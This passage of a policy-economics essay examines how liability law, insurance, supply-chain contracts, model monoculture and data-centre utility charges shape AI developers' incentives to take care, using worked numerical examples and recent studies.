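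The same idea works for the developer that owns 300. If a catastrophe does 1,500 of harm, the developer can't pay for 1,200 of it, so the unpaid harm averages 12 per release without care and 4 with it. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, and care cuts that chance by two-thirds, as it does for a catastrophe. If the developer pays 120 in punitive damages after a minor accident, it nets an average of −5 without care and 1 with it, the same as if it could pay for all the harm. The damages have to be ten times the average unpaid harm because only one careless release in ten causes a minor accident. For the same reason, Weil's $2 billion would be too little if most deployments as dangerous as the drug trial never ended up in court.

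Weil concedes that the method fails if such warnings are rare. The developer can't pay more than 300 after a minor accident either, so if the chance of one were below about 1%, it would skip care again. A developer might also prevent the minor accidents without preventing the catastrophe. If a filter costing 1 stopped every minor accident and did nothing else, the developer would buy it, skip care and net 6. Weil therefore wants the damages to depend on whether the precautions that prevent minor accidents also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

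There are legal obstacles too. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the victims' losses. In the drug-trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. State courts could change these doctrines, but Weil thinks legislatures are more likely to do so.

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the $2 billion would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that a regulator has to make a similar estimate when it decides how strict to be, and must make it before a failure has revealed anything about the system.

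### What insurers can and can't do

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance. If an insurer covers the full 1,500 and ignores its own costs, it can charge 15 for the careless release and 5 for the careful one. A developer that owns only 300 then has the same reason to take care as a rich one. Cover of 700 would be enough to make care the more profitable choice, since the developer would net about 3.7 with care and 3 without it.

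Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that insurers would judge risks more honestly than auditors whom developers choose and pay, because an insurer loses its own money when it is wrong. American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed to know which electrical equipment would cause fires. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurers can't do this unless developers are liable for the harm they cause, because otherwise developers have nothing to insure.

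Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers could tell a careful developer from a careless one. They describe how cyber insurance did little to reduce customers' risk. Victims hid attacks, so insurers had little data. Insurers assessed customers with questionnaires that missed technical details. They then set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

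In the example, if the insurer charges every developer the same, none gains by taking care, so the premium has to be 15 and the release doesn't go ahead. That is better than a careless release, but a careful one would have been worth 1. Even an insurer that can recognise care has its own costs to cover, and if these add more than 20% to the careful developer's premium, the careful release becomes unprofitable too. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a related objection, that strict liability would make customers pay higher prices to cover injuries that the victims' own health insurance already covers.

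Cyber insurers may have a better record than Schwarcz and Wolff suggest. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses, and that they can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess. Weil still wants the law to make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and Schwarcz and Wolff want companies to report incidents. The proposals complement each other, since insurers need a history of incidents to price risk accurately.

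Insurance can't cover the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which no insurer could pay. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little reason to include the risk in its premiums, just as a developer with few assets has little reason to prevent the catastrophe.

One remedy is to make every frontier developer pay part of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes. The Price-Anderson Act imposes such a rule on the American nuclear power industry. Suppose ten developers each have assets of 300, and the other nine must cover the 1,200 that the responsible one can't pay. A developer would still gain 2 on average by skipping care. But its care would save the others 8 on average, so they have good reason to pay for it or insist on it. They would still have to agree on who pays, so the rule turns a harm to outsiders into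 a collective action problem among the developers.

Liability can't make a developer pay for the harm it causes by speeding up a race. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next model hurts someone. No court would hold Meta responsible for that injury.

### Who should take care along the supply chain

Frontier developers sell access to their models to companies that build products on them, so a developer's carelessness can have consequences for others. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto small companies that can't test or fix the underlying model.

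*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and several downstream firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. Only the firms pay directly for accidents, but the provider still has a reason to prevent them because it can negotiate a higher fee for a safer model.

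Suppose safety work by the provider costs 6 and saves five firms 2 each. If the provider captures half of those savings through its fees, it gets only 5 and doesn't do the work, though the industry would gain 4 overall. The firms would all be better off if they each paid the provider a little more, but separate fee negotiations don't produce that payment. Tsoy suggests subsidizing the provider, partly through a tax on the industry. In this example, a subsidy of just over 1 would be enough.

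Downstream firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. If a firm spends 3 to avoid 2 in accident costs, and the lower accident costs let it take 2 in profit from rivals, it gains 1 while the industry loses 1. So competition doesn't always erode care. Customers don't necessarily get too much safety, though, because industry profit leaves out the harm to them. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, but explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its customers, but it has much less reason to pay for one that can't help terrorists.

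Tsoy also finds that if the firms are solvent, moving a given liability from them to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges the firms for it. If so, the contracts that the Future of Life Institute objects to may do little harm among such firms. But if an accident would bankrupt a start-up, moving its liability to a rich provider increases the incentive to be careful.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches the more worrying result that weak regulation can backfire. In its model, a provider makes a system partly safe, a specialist company makes it safer, and the two share revenue that rises with the system's final safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

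| Rule | Provider's contribution to safety | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| **Specialist must reach 0.49** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| **Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These figures assume that the two split revenue equally. With no rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the safety of whatever it receives, so a provider that does less gets a less safe product and less revenue. Once the law requires 0.49, the provider can do nothing and let the specialist make up the difference. The specialist then barely breaks even, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. A strict rule for both makes the product safer and raises both profits, because each can then rely on the other to do its share.

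In Tsoy's model, unlike Laufer and colleagues', a minimum standard never lowers safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the negotiation also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before anyone invests, so the provider keeps half the revenue even if it leaves the work to the specialist. Tsoy's provider negotiates after investing and earns a lower fee if its model is unsafe. Tsoy's downstream firms also raise the product to their preferred safety level whatever model they receive, so a standard below that level has no effect.

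Regulators could check contracts to see which theoretical model is closer to reality. If providers get a fixed share of revenue and customers can't renegotiate when an AI system turns out to be unsafe, a weak rule for customers alone is risky. A standard for both providers and customers would be sensible in either case, provided it isn't so strict that companies give up on useful products.

### When everyone relies on the same model

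A company that chooses the most reliable model may make society more fragile. Suppose ten hospitals can all use a model that fails on 2% of days, or each use a different one that fails on 3%. The shared model is better for any one hospital. But then all ten fail on the same days, about seven a year, and no hospital can take another's patients. With separate models that fail independently, half or more of the hospitals would fail together about once in 500 years. When a hospital chooses a model, it doesn't count the crowding it causes elsewhere, so this is also an externality.

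Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that shared dependence can do harm even without a breakdown. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and each can rank them with its own staff or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they share its mistakes, and a good applicant whom it underrates has no second chance. The firms can then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet their hires are worse on average than if both had relied on their staff.

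Different models may offer less protection than their number suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

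In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that AI's dependence on a few models creates a similar risk of widespread failure for insurers, who stay solvent because their customers don't usually all claim at once. Insurers could charge more for cover on a widely used model. Hospitals and banks could also keep a backup model and test whether it fails on the same cases as their main one.

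### Who pays for data centres

A data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a utility has 100 in grid costs and sells 100 units, so customers pay 1 per unit towards the grid. A data centre then buys another 50 units. That charge falls to 0.87 if the new lines and substations for the data centre cost 30, but rises to 1.20 if they cost 80. If the utility spends the 80 and the data centre never opens, the existing customers pay 1.80 per unit.

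Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) found in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* that growing demand between 2019 and 2024, before the recent boom, tended to lower a state's average prices. But growing demand can raise prices when supply is short. PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, pays power stations in advance to be available. In 2025 its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of these payments for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Some of the money is a windfall for the owners of existing power stations rather than a loss to society, but electricity customers still have to pay it.

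In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a rule for one large utility, AEP Ohio, that makes new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests to connect then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many developers had apparently reserved power they weren't sure they needed, which they could do because other customers carried the risk. In the example above, this kind of rule protects neighbours from the charge of 1.80. It doesn't stop new demand from raising the price of power itself, so data centres may also need to pay for new supply.

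Data centres' water use is mostly a local problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Cooling systems that use less water often need more electricity, so a charge on water alone could shift the cost to electricity customers.

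Voters have become much less willing to bear these costs. On 3 November 2026 they voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

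The votes can't establish who bears the costs, because people may misjudge the effect on their bills, and towns with strong opposition were probably more likely to hold a vote. The votes do give residents bargaining power. A town that can refuse a data centre can demand that the developer pay for the grid connection, limit water use in a drought and leave a deposit in case the centre closes early. But the town bargains only for itself, so if the data centre raises electricity prices across several states, people elsewhere need a regulator to make the developer pay.
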